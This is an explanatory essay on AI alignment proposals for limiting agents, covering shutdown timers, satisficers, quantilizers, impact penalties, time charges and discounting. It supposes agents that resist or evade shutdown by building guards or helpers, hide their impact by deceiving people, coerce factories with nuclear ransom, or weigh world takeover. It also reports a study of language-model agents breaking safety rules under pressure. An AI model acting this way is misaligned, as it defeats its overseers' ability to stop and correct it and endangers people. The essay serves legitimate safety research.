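The designer could make the check last for the whole of the next day, or 86,400 steps. The proof still holds if some policy can keep the agent off all day with certainty, and the agent is then off throughout the day with probability at least 0.99. But anything that might turn the agent on during that day now lowers its expected utility. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that its owner will start it again the next morning for another ten-minute load. At 60,000 per step, the expected penalty is 360,000, which is 600 times the most utility it could get from the laundry task.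 This would give it a strong reason to break its own power button before the deadline or leave a helper on guard. A short check avoids this incentive, which is a good reason to keep the check short and prevent a restart some other way.

### What the test counts as off

The penalty depends on a test of whether the agent is shut down. In the mathematical models Dalrymple discusses, shutdown is a state the world can never leave, so nothing further can happen, through either the agent or a helper. A real test has to check some condition of a real machine, such as whether the main program is running.

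In the talk from MIRI, the broom could exploit a loose test by meeting the technical definition of suspension while a program it had started kept filling the cauldron. The timer weakens the motive for this. Work after step 600 earns nothing, so the agent doesn't build a helper to keep folding forever, as it would under formula C. But if the test covers only the main program, the agent has no more reason to stop a helper than it had under formula B, even if the penalty is a thousand times larger.

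If the test did cover helpers, the same penalty would be very effective. A machine certain to still be running at step 601 would incur a penalty of 60,000, far more than a small improvement in folding could add to the utility. The formula can deter whatever the test detects, so most of the remaining difficulty is in writing the test.

A test can also check too little about how the agent switches off. Suppose the agent with the switch that works 99 times in 100 can instead destroy its own battery in one step, without fail. If it uses the switch, it stops folding after step 597 and expects a total of 596.94, whereas destroying the battery lets it fold through step 599 and earn 599. The test treats both endings alike, so the agent destroys the battery. *Shutdown utility function*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, calls for more than passing a test. The objective should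 make a capable agent switch itself off and do nothing else. According to the entry, an objective for safely abandoning all earlier plans with little effect on the world and saving the AI to disk with its log files intact would be better still.

### Bounded work inside a larger scheme

A commenter objected that Dalrymple's timer had little to do with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, because the agent takes no instructions after it starts and would resist being stopped early. Dalrymple agreed that it was hardly corrigibility at all and said it fitted better under "bounded optimisation", meaning a limit on how long a system pursues a goal. He also noted that the timer does not remove incentives that come from the task or the surroundings, such as other agents offering help now in return for favours later, and that an agent may still seek power within its time limit.

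Dalrymple saw the timer's main use as a part of larger systems that hand out short tasks. His plan, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which he published as davidad, has a top-level policy that makes high-level decisions and passes detailed work to agents with very short time limits. In discussing the timer, he said that people would decide whether to run the top-level policy again when its time expired, and that this policy would decide automatically whether to run the agents below it again.

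davidad's plan suggests a limit of some decades for the top-level policy, but in the discussion of the timer he spoke of days. The proof gives no reason to prefer either figure. With C = 100, it guarantees a shutdown probability of 0.99 for a run of any length, because the penalty grows in proportion to the time limit. The limit has to be based on a judgement of how much the agent could do in that time. davidad describes the choice as a balance between the harm of certain changes becoming locked in and the time people need to solve a more ambitious form of the alignment problem.

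Restarting also creates a risk in training. If rewards from a later run influence how the system learns to act in an earlier one, it learns to work toward rewards beyond the earlier run's deadline. For example, it might spend a first ten-minute run building equipment to use in a second. Dalrymple accepted a proposal for repeated runs with a pause for deliberation between them, on the condition that the pause also cuts off the influence of later rewards.

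In March 2024 davidad marked the plan as largely outdated and replaced by the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. ARIA's revised plan for that programme, *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, moves £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning systems to developing tools. It also puts more weight on making society resilient, because timely international agreement on the programme's safety procedure for AI systems has become less likely.

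## The case for limiting effort as well as time

A shutdown timer limits how long the laundry agent can gain utility, but not how hard it works in that time. An agent that maximizes expected utility will use any resources that raise the expectation even slightly, and it may keep doing so after the job looks finished. Capping the utility, so that a finished job leaves nothing more to gain, doesn't limit effort either, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, showed using the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*.

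### A cauldron to fill by 1 pm

Suppose the broom's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by 1 pm, and 0 otherwise. As Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* points out, this goal concerns one small region of space, ends at a set time and has a maximum utility of 1. It looks like a task that the broom could finish and then stop working on.

The broom maximizes expected utility, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full. Under Cromwell's rule, a reasoner never assigns a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to a claim that could conceivably turn out otherwise. The cauldron looks full, but the broom's camera may be faulty, its memory may be corrupted, or the cauldron may have a slow leak. Another bucket might raise the probability from 0.999 to 0.9999, and the utility function has no penalty for the extra effort. Further work can always raise the probability slightly more, so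 the broom does as much as it can.

Yudkowsky (2016) gives the same comparison between a 99.9 and a 99.99 per cent chance of a full cauldron in *AI Alignment*, the slides of a talk at Stanford. In the transcript, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, he adds that the broom would start other brooms in case something happened to the original. A spare broom makes a full cauldron a little more likely. *Shutdown-Seeking AI* uses the term "entrenchment" for the general pattern in which an agent that has achieved its goal keeps working to reduce the remaining small risks of failure.

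The cap and the deadline help a little. If the broom carries one bucket a minute and fills the cauldron at noon, it can pour only 60 more before 1 pm. The cap also gives it a reason to avoid gambles. Once the probability of a full cauldron is 0.9999, any plan that adds more than a one-in-10,000 chance of an empty one makes things worse, so seizing the town's water supply is a bad idea if the attempt is likelier than that to provoke someone into smashing the cauldron. A broom that earned a point for every bucket, for ever, might try a plan that would probably fail if success meant enormously more buckets. This protection weakens as the agent becomes more capable, because it can try more of the extreme plans safely.

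### Doubt about the clock

The 60 extra buckets are a limit only if the broom is certain when 1 pm has passed. Let p be the probability, in the agent's view, that the deadline is still to come. If the deadline has passed, every plan has the same utility, so the expected utility of a plan is

p × (its expected utility if time remains) + (1 − p) × (an amount that is the same for every plan).

Neither the factor p nor the fixed amount changes which plan ranks highest. An agent that sees only a one-in-a-million chance that time remains therefore makes the same choice as it would if it knew that time remained. Linda Linsefors, who has proposed penalizing agents for the time they use, pointed out that such an agent keeps maximizing for the cases in which it still has time, and that its behaviour becomes more and more crazy as those cases become less likely.

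The behaviour becomes crazy because, after the deadline, the agent's actions affect its utility only if its evidence about the time is wrong. Suppose the laundry agent is still running the next morning. If its ten minutes aren't up, then its clock is wrong, the daylight in the window is misleading, and the person who has come to fetch a shirt may not be the owner. The agent plans for that situation, so it might guard the laundry from her.

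An agent could even look for ways to change the past. In *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, Armstrong imagines an agent that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year and gives a 0.1 per cent chance that time travel is possible. After about 70 years, a reward is worth roughly 0.1 per cent of what it would have been worth at the start, and from then on searching for a way back has the highest expected value. With a fixed deadline, the agent would have this incentive as soon as the deadline passed, however small the chance of time travel, because later rewards have no weight.

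Dalrymple answered a version of this objection to his timer. The agent could gain at most D, or 600 units for the laundry, by improving its past score, and it would lose 60,000 if it were on at the check. This penalty deters the agent only before the check. He also noted that every reinforcement learning algorithm he knew of treats past reward as fixed, so time travel is a problem mainly for idealized agents. The timer handles the more ordinary problem of a faulty clock fairly well, since an agent that is unsure of the time will usually stop early. But the agent must then also account for uncertainty about whether it is really off.

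### Doubt about being off

The laundry agent whose switch works 99 times in 100 gives itself three tries and misses the deadline in one run in a million. With a penalty of 60,000, this remaining risk costs it 0.06 units of reward on average. A helper that removed the risk, perhaps a small robot that checks the main program and pulls its plug if necessary, would therefore be worth up to 0.06 units, or 0.06 of a step of folding. The helper is a kind of insurance, and its value depends on the constant C that sets the size of the penalty:

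| C | Penalty | Guaranteed probability of being off | Value of removing a one-in-a-million doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,200 | 0.5 | 0.0012 |
| 100 | 60,000 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 6,000,000 | 0.9999 | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 600,000,000 | 0.999999 | 600 |

Like Dalrymple's proof, the guarantees in the table assume that some policy is certain to shut the agent down. A smaller C makes the insurance less attractive, but it also weakens the guarantee, which at C = 2 is only a 50% chance of shutdown.

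TekhneMakre, a commenter on Dalrymple's timer, argued that an agent may expect not to be completely sure that its time is up or that it has shut down. It then has a reason to keep some influence over the world after its shutdown, so that something can finish switching it off. The definition of shutdown would have to forbid such influence while the agent was searching for a way to have it.

Dalrymple replied that an agent with a perfectly reliable way to shut down needs no insurance. If the agent had a small probability ε of failing to shut down, he guessed that the incentive would be too weak to make building a successor worthwhile, as long as C didn't exceed 1/ε. The table supports his guess at C = 100. But if ε is one in a million, his condition allows any C up to a million, where the insurance is worth as much as the whole laundry task. The insurance is worth less than one step of folding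 only if C is below about 1,670.

TekhneMakre answered that this reply holds only if the helper requires the agent to give up some utility. An agent that is very confident it has finished its task with half a day left will pursue whatever small gains in expected utility remain. Suppose the basket holds only 20 shirts. The agent finishes them at step 300 and can earn nothing by folding for the remaining 300 steps. It gives up nothing by spending those steps on a guard, so a gain of even 0.0012 units is enough reason to do so.

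The idle agent could switch off at step 301, which would leave it 300 tries with an unreliable switch. Repeated tries deal with a switch that sticks at random, but not with a fault that affects every try, such as wiring that keeps the computer running after its power light goes out. The agent would therefore have a reason to prepare for such faults before using the switch. TekhneMakre's argument is the stronger one for an agent that maximizes exactly. How elaborate the guard would be is less clear, because a guard can also do harm, for instance by pressing the power button at the wrong moment and turning the agent back on.

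### Accepting a good enough plan

The property missing from all these agents is often called mild optimization, which MIRI explains informally as not trying too hard. The simplest way to get it is satisficing. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level. For the broom, Yudkowsky's rule is that a policy is acceptable if

E[U | policy] ≥ 0.95.

A satisficing broom finds a policy that is reasonably sure to fill the cauldron, carries it out and does no more. The original utility function already capped how much an outcome could be worth, and satisficing also caps how good a plan needs to be. A policy with a 0.9999 probability of success is no more acceptable than one with a probability of 0.96, so the broom has no reason to keep searching for a more certain one.

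A satisficer also needs the original cap on utility. Suppose its utility is the number of paperclips it makes and its target is an expected nine. A gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance of ten billion paperclips, and otherwise none, is worth ten on average, so the satisficer may accept it and almost certainly make nothing. With an indicator utility, an expected utility of 0.95 means a 95 per cent chance of success, so such an unlikely gamble can't meet a target of 0.95.

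Satisficing leaves open what happens after the deadline, and much of what happens before it. Arbital notes that the broom could meet its target by flooding the whole workshop, or fill the cauldron properly and destroy the world after 1 pm. The laundry agent's two folding machines, which finish the pile with probabilities of 0.990 and 0.991, both meet a threshold of 0.95. The agent therefore no longer prefers the machine without a stop routine. This is an improvement, but the agent still has no reason to avoid that machine.

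Armstrong described an agent that needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can reach it by waiting one minute and then pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent could do only that, or it could first send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese. The satisficing rule permits both because nobody has defined the "minimum required", and the designer has to deliberately add any preference for doing only the minimum.

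A satisficing rule at the top level doesn't stop other parts of the system from maximizing. Arbital warns that a subprocess may still try to improve something, such as the system's use of memory, as far as possible. A satisficing laundry agent could also start a maximizing helper program to do the folding, then meet its own target and switch off while the helper keeps running.

### Whether a satisficer stays a satisficer

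Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that becoming a maximizer is an easy way for a satisficer that can rewrite itself to reach its target. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so, other things being equal, expected utility is at least as high with the maximizer. If reaching the target would take a complicated plan but rewriting itself is simple, the satisficer can rewrite itself and leave the planning to the maximizer. Armstrong made an exception for cases where other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers.

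The title claims more than this argument proves. If the satisficer already has a good enough plan, becoming a maximizer is another acceptable plan and not a better one. Commenters made this objection, and one of them supplied a case in which rewriting really is necessary. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss:

- If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips.
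- If she wins, the host offers her 9. If she refuses, she gets 10 instead.

As a satisficer, Sally would accept the 9, because it meets her target. Her expected total before the toss is then ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer, she would refuse the 9 and take the 10, which would raise her expected total to ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so she can meet her target only by changing herself.

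Armstrong accepted the example. But Sally's problem arises because she judges each choice separately. If she chose a whole policy before the toss, including "refuse the first offer", and then kept to it, she would reach 9 without rewriting anything. Yudkowsky's rule for the broom applies to whole policies, so it avoids this problem if the broom keeps to the policy it chose. When only the best policy reaches the target, such an agent still behaves like a maximizer. A designer can reduce this risk by setting a target that many ordinary policies meet.

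Another idea from the discussion is to require that the agent's expected utility never fall below the target after reaching it. Armstrong objected that the agent would then blind itself or turn itself off, since its estimate can't fall if no new information arrives. Turning itself off is nearly what the owner of a laundry agent wants, but the agent could do it halfway through the folding, once its plan looked promising, and the requirement wouldn't make it stop its helpers first.

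### Choosing at random from ordinary behaviour

Satisficing does not specify which acceptable plan the agent will pick. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a rule that does limit this, in an agent that she calls a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a maximizer whose task is to win money on the stock market and which has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer chooses its plan like this:

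1. Take a source of ordinary plans, such as the ways in which people have done the job before. Write B(a) for the probability that this source produces plan a.
2. Rank the plans by expected utility.
3. Keep the best fraction q of them, counted by probability, and pick one at random in proportion to B.

At q = 1, the agent imitates ordinary behaviour. As q approaches 0, its choice approaches the best plan the source could produce. At q = 0.01, it picks from the best 1 per cent of plans, which is roughly as selective as drawing 100 ordinary plans and using the best.

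Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer chooses plan a. Discarding the rest of the plans makes each remaining one at most 1/q times as likely as before, so Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q. Now let h(a) be the harm that plan a can be expected to do, on any scale that never goes below zero. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all plans gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from ordinary behaviour.

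If people doing the laundry flood the room once in a million loads, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 floods it at most once in 10,000. The proof works for any kind of harm, including kinds the designer never thought of, and for harm at any time. A fire that starts at midnight counts as much as one before step 600, even though the utility function ignores the later fire. A satisficer gives no such assurance. The quantilizer also draws one plan and carries it out, so it doesn't search for ever greater certainty unless a fair share of ordinary people would have done so.

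The bound gives little protection against harms that are common in ordinary behaviour. Suppose people leave a folding machine running in one load in 100. At q = 0.01, the upper limit on the probability that the quantilizer does so is 100 × 0.01 = 1, which any probability satisfies. Machines without a stop routine finish the pile slightly more often, so plans that use them might make up the entire best 1 per cent. To prevent this, the designer would need a source of plans in which people almost always switch their machines off.

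The designer should have the agent draw one plan for the whole ten minutes. If the agent instead quantilizes each of its 600 steps separately, the factor of 100 can multiply at every step, making the combined bound useless. A larger q gives a tighter bound on harm but less skilful work, so quantilizing suits laundry better than a problem that people almost never solve. In a discussion of risk-averse AI in Forethought's newsletter, one participant called training a quantilizer an open problem.

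### Penalties for side effects

A designer can also keep the maximizer and charge it for changing the world. Yudkowsky writes the broom's utility as

- 1 − Impact, if the cauldron is full
- 0 − Impact, if it is empty.

If another bucket raises the probability of a full cauldron by 0.0009 and adds 0.001 to the impact, the broom stops pouring. This works only if the designer measures impact in a way that counts extra effort as extra impact.

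One measure counts the things that the agent's actions affect. It seems to work until the agent learns about gravity and realizes that everything it moves affects every other particle, however slightly. All actions then have the same impact, and the penalty no longer discourages anything in particular. Yudkowsky therefore considers a measure of distance. It compares the world after action a with the world after a special action ∅, which means doing nothing:

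Impact(a) = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(∅)‖,

where xᵢ is the state of item i in the agent's model, and the sum covers all the items. He describes three ways in which this goes wrong. An agent that cures a patient's cancer may make sure that the patient still dies, to keep the death statistics unchanged. Weather is chaotic, so almost any action will eventually put the molecules of the air in different places, and the agent may as well move them wherever it likes. It may also try to make everything look as though it had done nothing, which could include deceiving people.

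These failures all occur because the agent is still a maximizer, and the penalty gives it another quantity to improve without limit. Once the cauldron is almost certainly full, the penalty may make the broom stop pouring, but the broom can still work on reducing its impact a little further.

Impact penalties are more promising for what happens after the deadline, because the sum can include later times. A folding machine still running the next day would then count against the laundry agent, as would the extra baskets from its ordering script. But extending the sum also gives the agent a reason to undo its work. It gets full credit for shirts folded at step 600, and from then on the folded pile counts as a difference from the world in which it did nothing. It can reduce that difference by leaving behind a helper that unfolds the shirts at step 601. Stopping the sum at the deadline removes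 this incentive, but it also removes the protection against the machine and the script.

Some impact penalties are also time-inconsistent, so they lose the consistency that makes the timer stable. In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong (2020) traces the problem to penalties that depend on the best the agent could do with the policies available to it. One example is attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing how well it could achieve various other goals. Armstrong found that the problem does not come from using a baseline of inaction that resets at every turn. An inconsistent agent can have a reason to restrict its own future choices or edit its goal in advance.

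A utility function could penalize effort itself instead of its effects. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* considers penalizing an agent for thinking. This is possible in principle for an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it acts on, because its utility function can refer to the agent's own computation. According to the article, some of the best strategies under any such penalty would probably evade it. The laundry agent might, for instance, pass its hardest planning to a program on another computer. But finding a clever evasion also takes thought, so even a crude penalty could make the agent less likely to find one.

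These proposals all keep a utility function but weaken the AI's search for high values of it. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* explores agents that have no utility function, on the grounds that there may be no objective that an AI can safely maximize.

### A timer with a modest target

TekhneMakre and Dalrymple both thought that satisficing might work well with a shutdown timer, though neither worked out the details. The inequality behind Dalrymple's guarantee can be adapted for the purpose. Suppose the agent accepts any policy with an expected total of at least A, counting both the folding and the penalty. Even with perfect folding, an accepted policy that is off with probability p must satisfy

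τ₁ × r_max − (1 − p) × C × D ≥ A.

For the laundry agent, the best possible total is 600 and the penalty is 60,000. With a target of 500, the probability that it is still on is at most 100/60,000, or one in 600. The agent therefore has to be careful about switching off, but it no longer has to fold perfectly.

Folding until step 597 and then using the switch is worth 596.94, almost 97 more than the target. Adding 0.06 with a guard doesn't affect whether the plan is acceptable, so doubt about the switch no longer gives the agent a reason to build a guard. TekhneMakre suggested that the timer might also discourage a satisficer from turning itself into an unlimited maximizer, because it would then be harder to shut down reliably. With these numbers, the agent would reject any rewrite that gave it more than a one-in-600 chance of being on at the check.

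Dalrymple suggested a tie-break that prefers plans using less energy. He meant it for an agent that has already reached its maximum expected utility, but it also suits one that has reached its target. If folding uses the same energy at every step and being off uses none, the laundry agent would fold for about 501 steps and then switch off, well before the deadline. It would also avoid building a guard that ran on the agent's battery. The tie-break would discourage a guard powered from the neighbour's socket only if the energy total included that power.

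## The case for charging the agent for time

Dalrymple's energy tie-break affects only the choice between plans that are otherwise equally acceptable. Linda Linsefors proposed a stronger version of this idea, in which every minute the agent uses lowers its utility. The agent maximizes

U(T) − λT.

Here T is the time at which the agent finishes, U(T) is the score for the state of the world at that time, and λ is the penalty for each minute the agent takes. U must be bounded, with a highest value Umax and a lowest value Umin. The designer sets λ, and the agent chooses T along with the rest of its plan.

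### Stopping when the work no longer pays

A designer who sets a fixed deadline has to guess how long the agent should work on the job. If the deadline is too early, the agent doesn't finish. If it is too late, the agent finishes early and uses the remaining time for tiny gains, as the idle laundry agent does when it builds a guard. Linsefors let the agent choose T because nobody knows in advance when the returns on further work will start to diminish.

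The designer still controls the maximum length of a run. Finishing immediately is worth at least Umin, and a run of T minutes is worth at most Umax − λT. A run of T minutes can therefore be the best plan only if Umax − λT ≥ Umin, which gives

T ≤ (Umax − Umin)/λ.

Suppose the agent is soaking a stained tablecloth. U is 1 if the stain has gone when the agent takes the cloth out, and 0 if it hasn't. The agent can't check without ending the soak, and its chance of success after T minutes is 1 − e^(−T/60). It should stop when another minute would raise that chance by only λ, the charge per minute, so (1/60) × e^(−T/60) = λ, or T = 60 × ln(1/(60λ)).

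| Price per minute (λ) | Agent stops after | Chance of success | Expected utility after the charge | Longest possible run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 169 minutes | 94% | 0.77 | 1,000 minutes |
| 0.002 | 127 minutes | 88% | 0.63 | 500 minutes |
| 0.01 | 31 minutes | 40% | 0.09 | 100 minutes |
| 0.02 | 0 minutes | 0% | 0 | 50 minutes |

Doubling the time penalty from 0.001 to 0.002 shortens the soak by 42 minutes and doubles the chance of failure. If the penalty is above about 0.017, the agent never starts.

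The limit is strict only if the agent fixes T at the start. If it can decide as it goes, the penalty for the minutes it has already used no longer affects its choice. Suppose it can see the stain and has a one-in-60 chance of removing it in each minute. However long it has worked, it expects to need another 60 minutes, and the penalty of 0.06 for that time is less than the gain of 1, so it never gives up. The formula then limits the average length of a run, and a designer who wants a firm limit on every run needs a fixed deadline as well.

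The charge also leaves the agent without a goal after T. Linsefors didn't want a strong optimizer running in that state, so she added a term for the probability that the agent is off at T, with "off" defined by a person's judgement. If the job is worth at most 1, this term has the same weight as the job, so the agent will accept a one-percentage-point drop in its chance of shutting down for slightly more than a one-point rise in its chance of finishing. For example, a plan with a 90 per cent chance of finishing and a 60 per cent chance of shutting down scores 1.5, the same as a plan that always shuts down but finishes half the time. The designer would do better to give shutdown a much larger weight, as Dalrymple's timer does.

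### Which clock to use

Linsefors preferred penalizing the agent for time to penalizing it for side effects because time is a single quantity that doesn't depend on anyone's values. She thought it was almost impossible to measure impact without relying on values, since the world can differ in too many ways. One commenter questioned this, asking why attainable utility preservation would need any information about values.

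She also preferred physical time to a count of computing steps, though she called this an intuition. Physical time passes while the agent thinks, acts, or waits for others to do its work. If the laundry agent were penalized only for its own computing steps, it could send its planning to another computer and wait without penalty.

The agent can't evade the charge by delegating, but the charge doesn't rise with the number of helpers. Running a hundred folding machines for ten minutes incurs the same charge as running one. If the hundred machines finish the pile in one minute instead of ten, the charge falls by 0.009, which may be enough reason for the agent to start them all.

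Linsefors saw that relativity makes physical time harder to define. Clocks that move differently measure different amounts of elapsed time, and observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, so the state of the world "at time T" has no unique meaning. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider an agent whose preferences depend on elapsed time. Such an agent might try to influence that time by travelling near the speed of light or close to a black hole. If the charge were based on the agent's own clock, an agent travelling at 87 per cent of the speed of light would be charged for 500 minutes while its helpers at home worked for 1,000.

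Stuart Armstrong replied that the designer can choose one frame of reference, for instance one based on the AI's position and speed at the start, and measure T in that frame. The agent's own clock then can't show more than T at the end, so travelling gives it no extra time to act. To cover cases such as wormholes, the run could end when either clock reaches T. Another commenter suggested penalizing the agent for the size of the region of space and time in which it works, or for the size of the region's boundary, to discourage oddly shaped regions. This would also increase the penalty for spreading a hundred machines across town. A faulty clock is a bigger problem than relativity for any machine likely to run soon.

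### Harsh shortcuts

Unlike a fixed deadline, a charge for time gives the agent a reason to hurry, which is the proposal's most serious weakness.

Suppose the agent needs a spare part that takes three weeks to arrive by post. At λ = 0.001, any plan longer than 1,000 minutes is worse than doing nothing. Three weeks is 30,240 minutes, so ordering the part is worth at most 1 − 30.24 = −29.24. A commenter on Linsefors's proposal imagined such an agent taking control of nuclear weapons and holding the world to ransom to make everyone at the factory work without a break. It could also build self-replicating machines, even if they were toxic or had no off-switch. If coercion has an 80 per cent chance of producing the part in five hours, it is worth 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the agent chooses it.

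A lower price reduces this pressure but also weakens the time limit:

- At λ = 0.00001, ordering by post is worth 0.70 and coercion 0.80, so the agent still prefers coercion.
- At λ = 0.000001, ordering by post is worth 0.97 and coercion 0.80, so the agent waits. The longest possible run is now a million minutes, or nearly two years.

Even at the lowest time penalty, the agent avoids coercion only because coercion is less likely to work. A more capable agent that could make coercion work with 99 per cent probability would choose it again.

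Linsefors didn't claim that the charge would prevent this. She expected it mainly to stop an agent from pursuing a slightly wrong goal to extremes, and to do little about side effects that nobody had specified. She therefore recommended adding a term for the probability that a person would judge the world at T to be no worse, and in no greater danger, than at the start. The commenter who raised the ransom example replied that this moves all the difficulty into the person's judgement, and that a large enough λ makes an AI safe and useless.

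Armstrong thought the charge might make such judgements more reliable, because an agent short of time might find honesty easier than fooling people. The charge would help if deception took longer than good work, but it often doesn't. If repairing a burst pipe takes 200 minutes and hiding the puddle takes 20, hiding the puddle reduces the agent's charge by 0.18.

There is some evidence that today's AI agents also cut corners under pressure. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) tested agents built on language models in tasks where safety rules conflicted with the user's request. In one case, the rules forbade flights, but the agent couldn't meet the user's deadline without one. Jiang and Tang report that agents under pressure broke safety rules to complete tasks, and that models with more advanced reasoning did so faster and justified the violations. Time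 limits were one of several sources of pressure, so the study doesn't show how much time pressure contributes by itself. Some tasks also had no acceptable solution, so the agent should have refused them.

*GAIN* (2026), a benchmark for decisions in which a rule conflicts with a goal, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 responded more reassuringly to various kinds of pressure, referring between 54 and 72 per cent of cases to a person, up from 31.3 per cent. Human participants under pressure instead followed the rule less often, in 42 to 52 per cent of cases, down from 71.8 per cent. A charge for time would discourage the agent from referring cases, because it would lose utility for every minute it waited for an answer. At λ = 0.001, an eight-hour wait would reduce its utility by 0.48, almost half the value of the job. The designer could stop the charge while the agent waits, but the agent would then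 have a reason to ask needless questions while its helpers worked.

### The search for the best plan

Another commenter objected that the agent still searches all plans and finishing times for the best combination. If a harsh plan works as well as a decent one but takes ten minutes less, it scores 0.01 higher, so the agent chooses it however much harm it does.

Linsefors penalizes physical time, including the time the agent spends thinking. The agent should therefore stop looking for a better plan once another minute of search is expected to gain less than 0.001 in utility. This limits search on a slow machine, but a computer a thousand times faster can do a thousand times as much search for the same penalty, so the limit weakens as hardware improves. The agent must also be able to control how long it searches, and the commenter wasn't sure how far it could.

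### Paying only for past achievements

Armstrong thought the charge would work well as a precaution alongside some other way of reducing the agent's impact. He suggested replacing the utility function with a reward for past achievements that stops at T. He worried that utility functions give an agent too much reason to keep control of the future, including by creating a helper and then switching itself off.

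The amendment matters most when U counts results that arrive after the agent has finished. Suppose the agent can spend two minutes writing a program that will have the tablecloth clean by evening. If U counts the clean cloth whenever it appears, the agent can choose T = 2, lose 0.002 for the time and let the program do the cleaning. This plan is worth about 0.998, compared with 0.77 if the agent soaks the cloth itself. If the reward covers only what the agent has achieved by T, the plan earns nothing because the cloth is still dirty after two minutes.

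An agent with this reward also gains nothing by continuing past T. But a part obtained by threats at minute 300 still counts as a past achievement, so the amendment doesn't remove the incentive for harsh shortcuts. The amendment also leaves helpers running, as does the similar repair to formula C.

### Discounting as a soft deadline

A designer can also penalize delay by discounting later results instead of subtracting a charge. If an agent's utility has a half-life of h minutes, a result t minutes away is worth 2^(−t/h) times as much as the same result now. Lattimore and Hutter mention that this kind of discounting can represent an agent that expects to die with a fixed probability at each step. With a half-life of one minute, the agent plans as though it faced a random deadline, with an even chance of being switched off in each minute.

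*Limiting an AGI's Context Temporally*, an online post by EulersApprentice, proposed giving an early AI a much shorter discounting half-life than people have, then lengthening it as confidence in the system grew. For an AI that values paperclips, the post estimates the gain from taking over the world at roughly 10^30, based on the Earth's 6 × 10^27 or so grams of matter and another factor of 100 for the benefit of being undisturbed. This is close to 2^100, so a gain 100 half-lives away is worth about as much as one paperclip now. By this estimate, an AI with a half-life of one second wouldn't find a takeover worthwhile if it took more than 100 seconds.

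With discounting, the estimated limit doesn't depend much on the size of the gain. If taking over the world were worth a million times more, the limit would rise by only 20 half-lives. With a linear charge, the limit grows in proportion to the gain, so a gain of 10^30 at λ = 0.001 would justify a run of 10^33 minutes. Discounting is therefore the better protection when nobody has capped the utility.

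But a short half-life also reduces the value of ordinary work. With a half-life of one minute, the agent would take the tablecloth out after about 86 seconds, with a 2 per cent chance of success. The half-life has to be nearly 11 hours for the agent to wait for a 94 per cent chance, as it does under the charge of 0.001. A hundred half-lives is then about 45 days, which gives a capable agent a long time to work on taking over the world.

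A commenter warned that a short-sighted AI might throw a brick at someone because it wanted to throw a brick, without caring where the brick would be two seconds later. EulersApprentice accepted this risk as better than an AI patient enough to take over the world, and said the brick would help show what was wrong with the utility function. This is a reasonable answer for a prototype that can't do much worse than throw a brick. Another objection is that a takeover that takes 200 half-lives still has a tiny but nonzero value, so an agent that loses nothing by starting one will do so.

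### Why the shape of the discount matters

Some commenters expected a competent AI to see the discount as an artificial restriction and remove it. EulersApprentice replied that the discount is part of what the AI values. An AI that wants results now won't make itself more patient, because then it wouldn't get them now.

This reply works for exponential discounting, in which each extra minute of delay reduces value by the same factor. The relative value of two results a minute apart therefore stays the same, however soon they will arrive. Lattimore and Hutter show that exponential discounting, which they call geometric, is the only time-consistent rule whose weights depend only on the length of the delay.

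Under hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe people, an agent's preference between two rewards can change as they get closer. In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, an agent divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + t. On Monday, it compares getting 16 on Tuesday with getting 30 on Wednesday. It values them at 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday, it values them at 16 and 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16. An exponential discounter with a half-life of one day values them at 8 and 7.5 on Monday and at 16 and 15 on Tuesday, so it prefers the 16 on both days.

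A hyperbolic agent has a reason to stop its later self from changing the plan. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it might restrict that self's information or intelligence, or rewrite its own utility function so that the divisor becomes 1 + t + m, where m is the time since the rewrite. The rewrite removes the inconsistency but also makes the agent more patient. At first, a one-day delay halves a reward. After 99 days, another day's delay reduces it by only about 1 per cent, so the agent has lost most of the short-sightedness the designer wanted.

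Even without any rewriting, hyperbolic discounting also makes a poor deadline. A prize of 10^30 is worth more than 1 until it is about 10^30 days away, whereas exponential discounting with a half-life of one day reduces its value to 1 when it is about 100 days away.

A short half-life also gives an agent reason to look for time travel sooner. At Armstrong's odds of 0.1 per cent, this happens after about ten half-lives. In *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, Armstrong proposes regularly cutting the weight on past results, perhaps to zero, and compensating the agent for the change. He admits that the agent could still create helpers to research time travel and return with extra resources for the present, and suggests capping utility to limit what they could add. One commenter thought 0.1 per cent was too high by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Armstrong answered that exponential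 shrinkage eventually offsets such differences, and with a half-life of one minute it offsets 100 orders of magnitude in about five and a half hours.

### Short plans that add up

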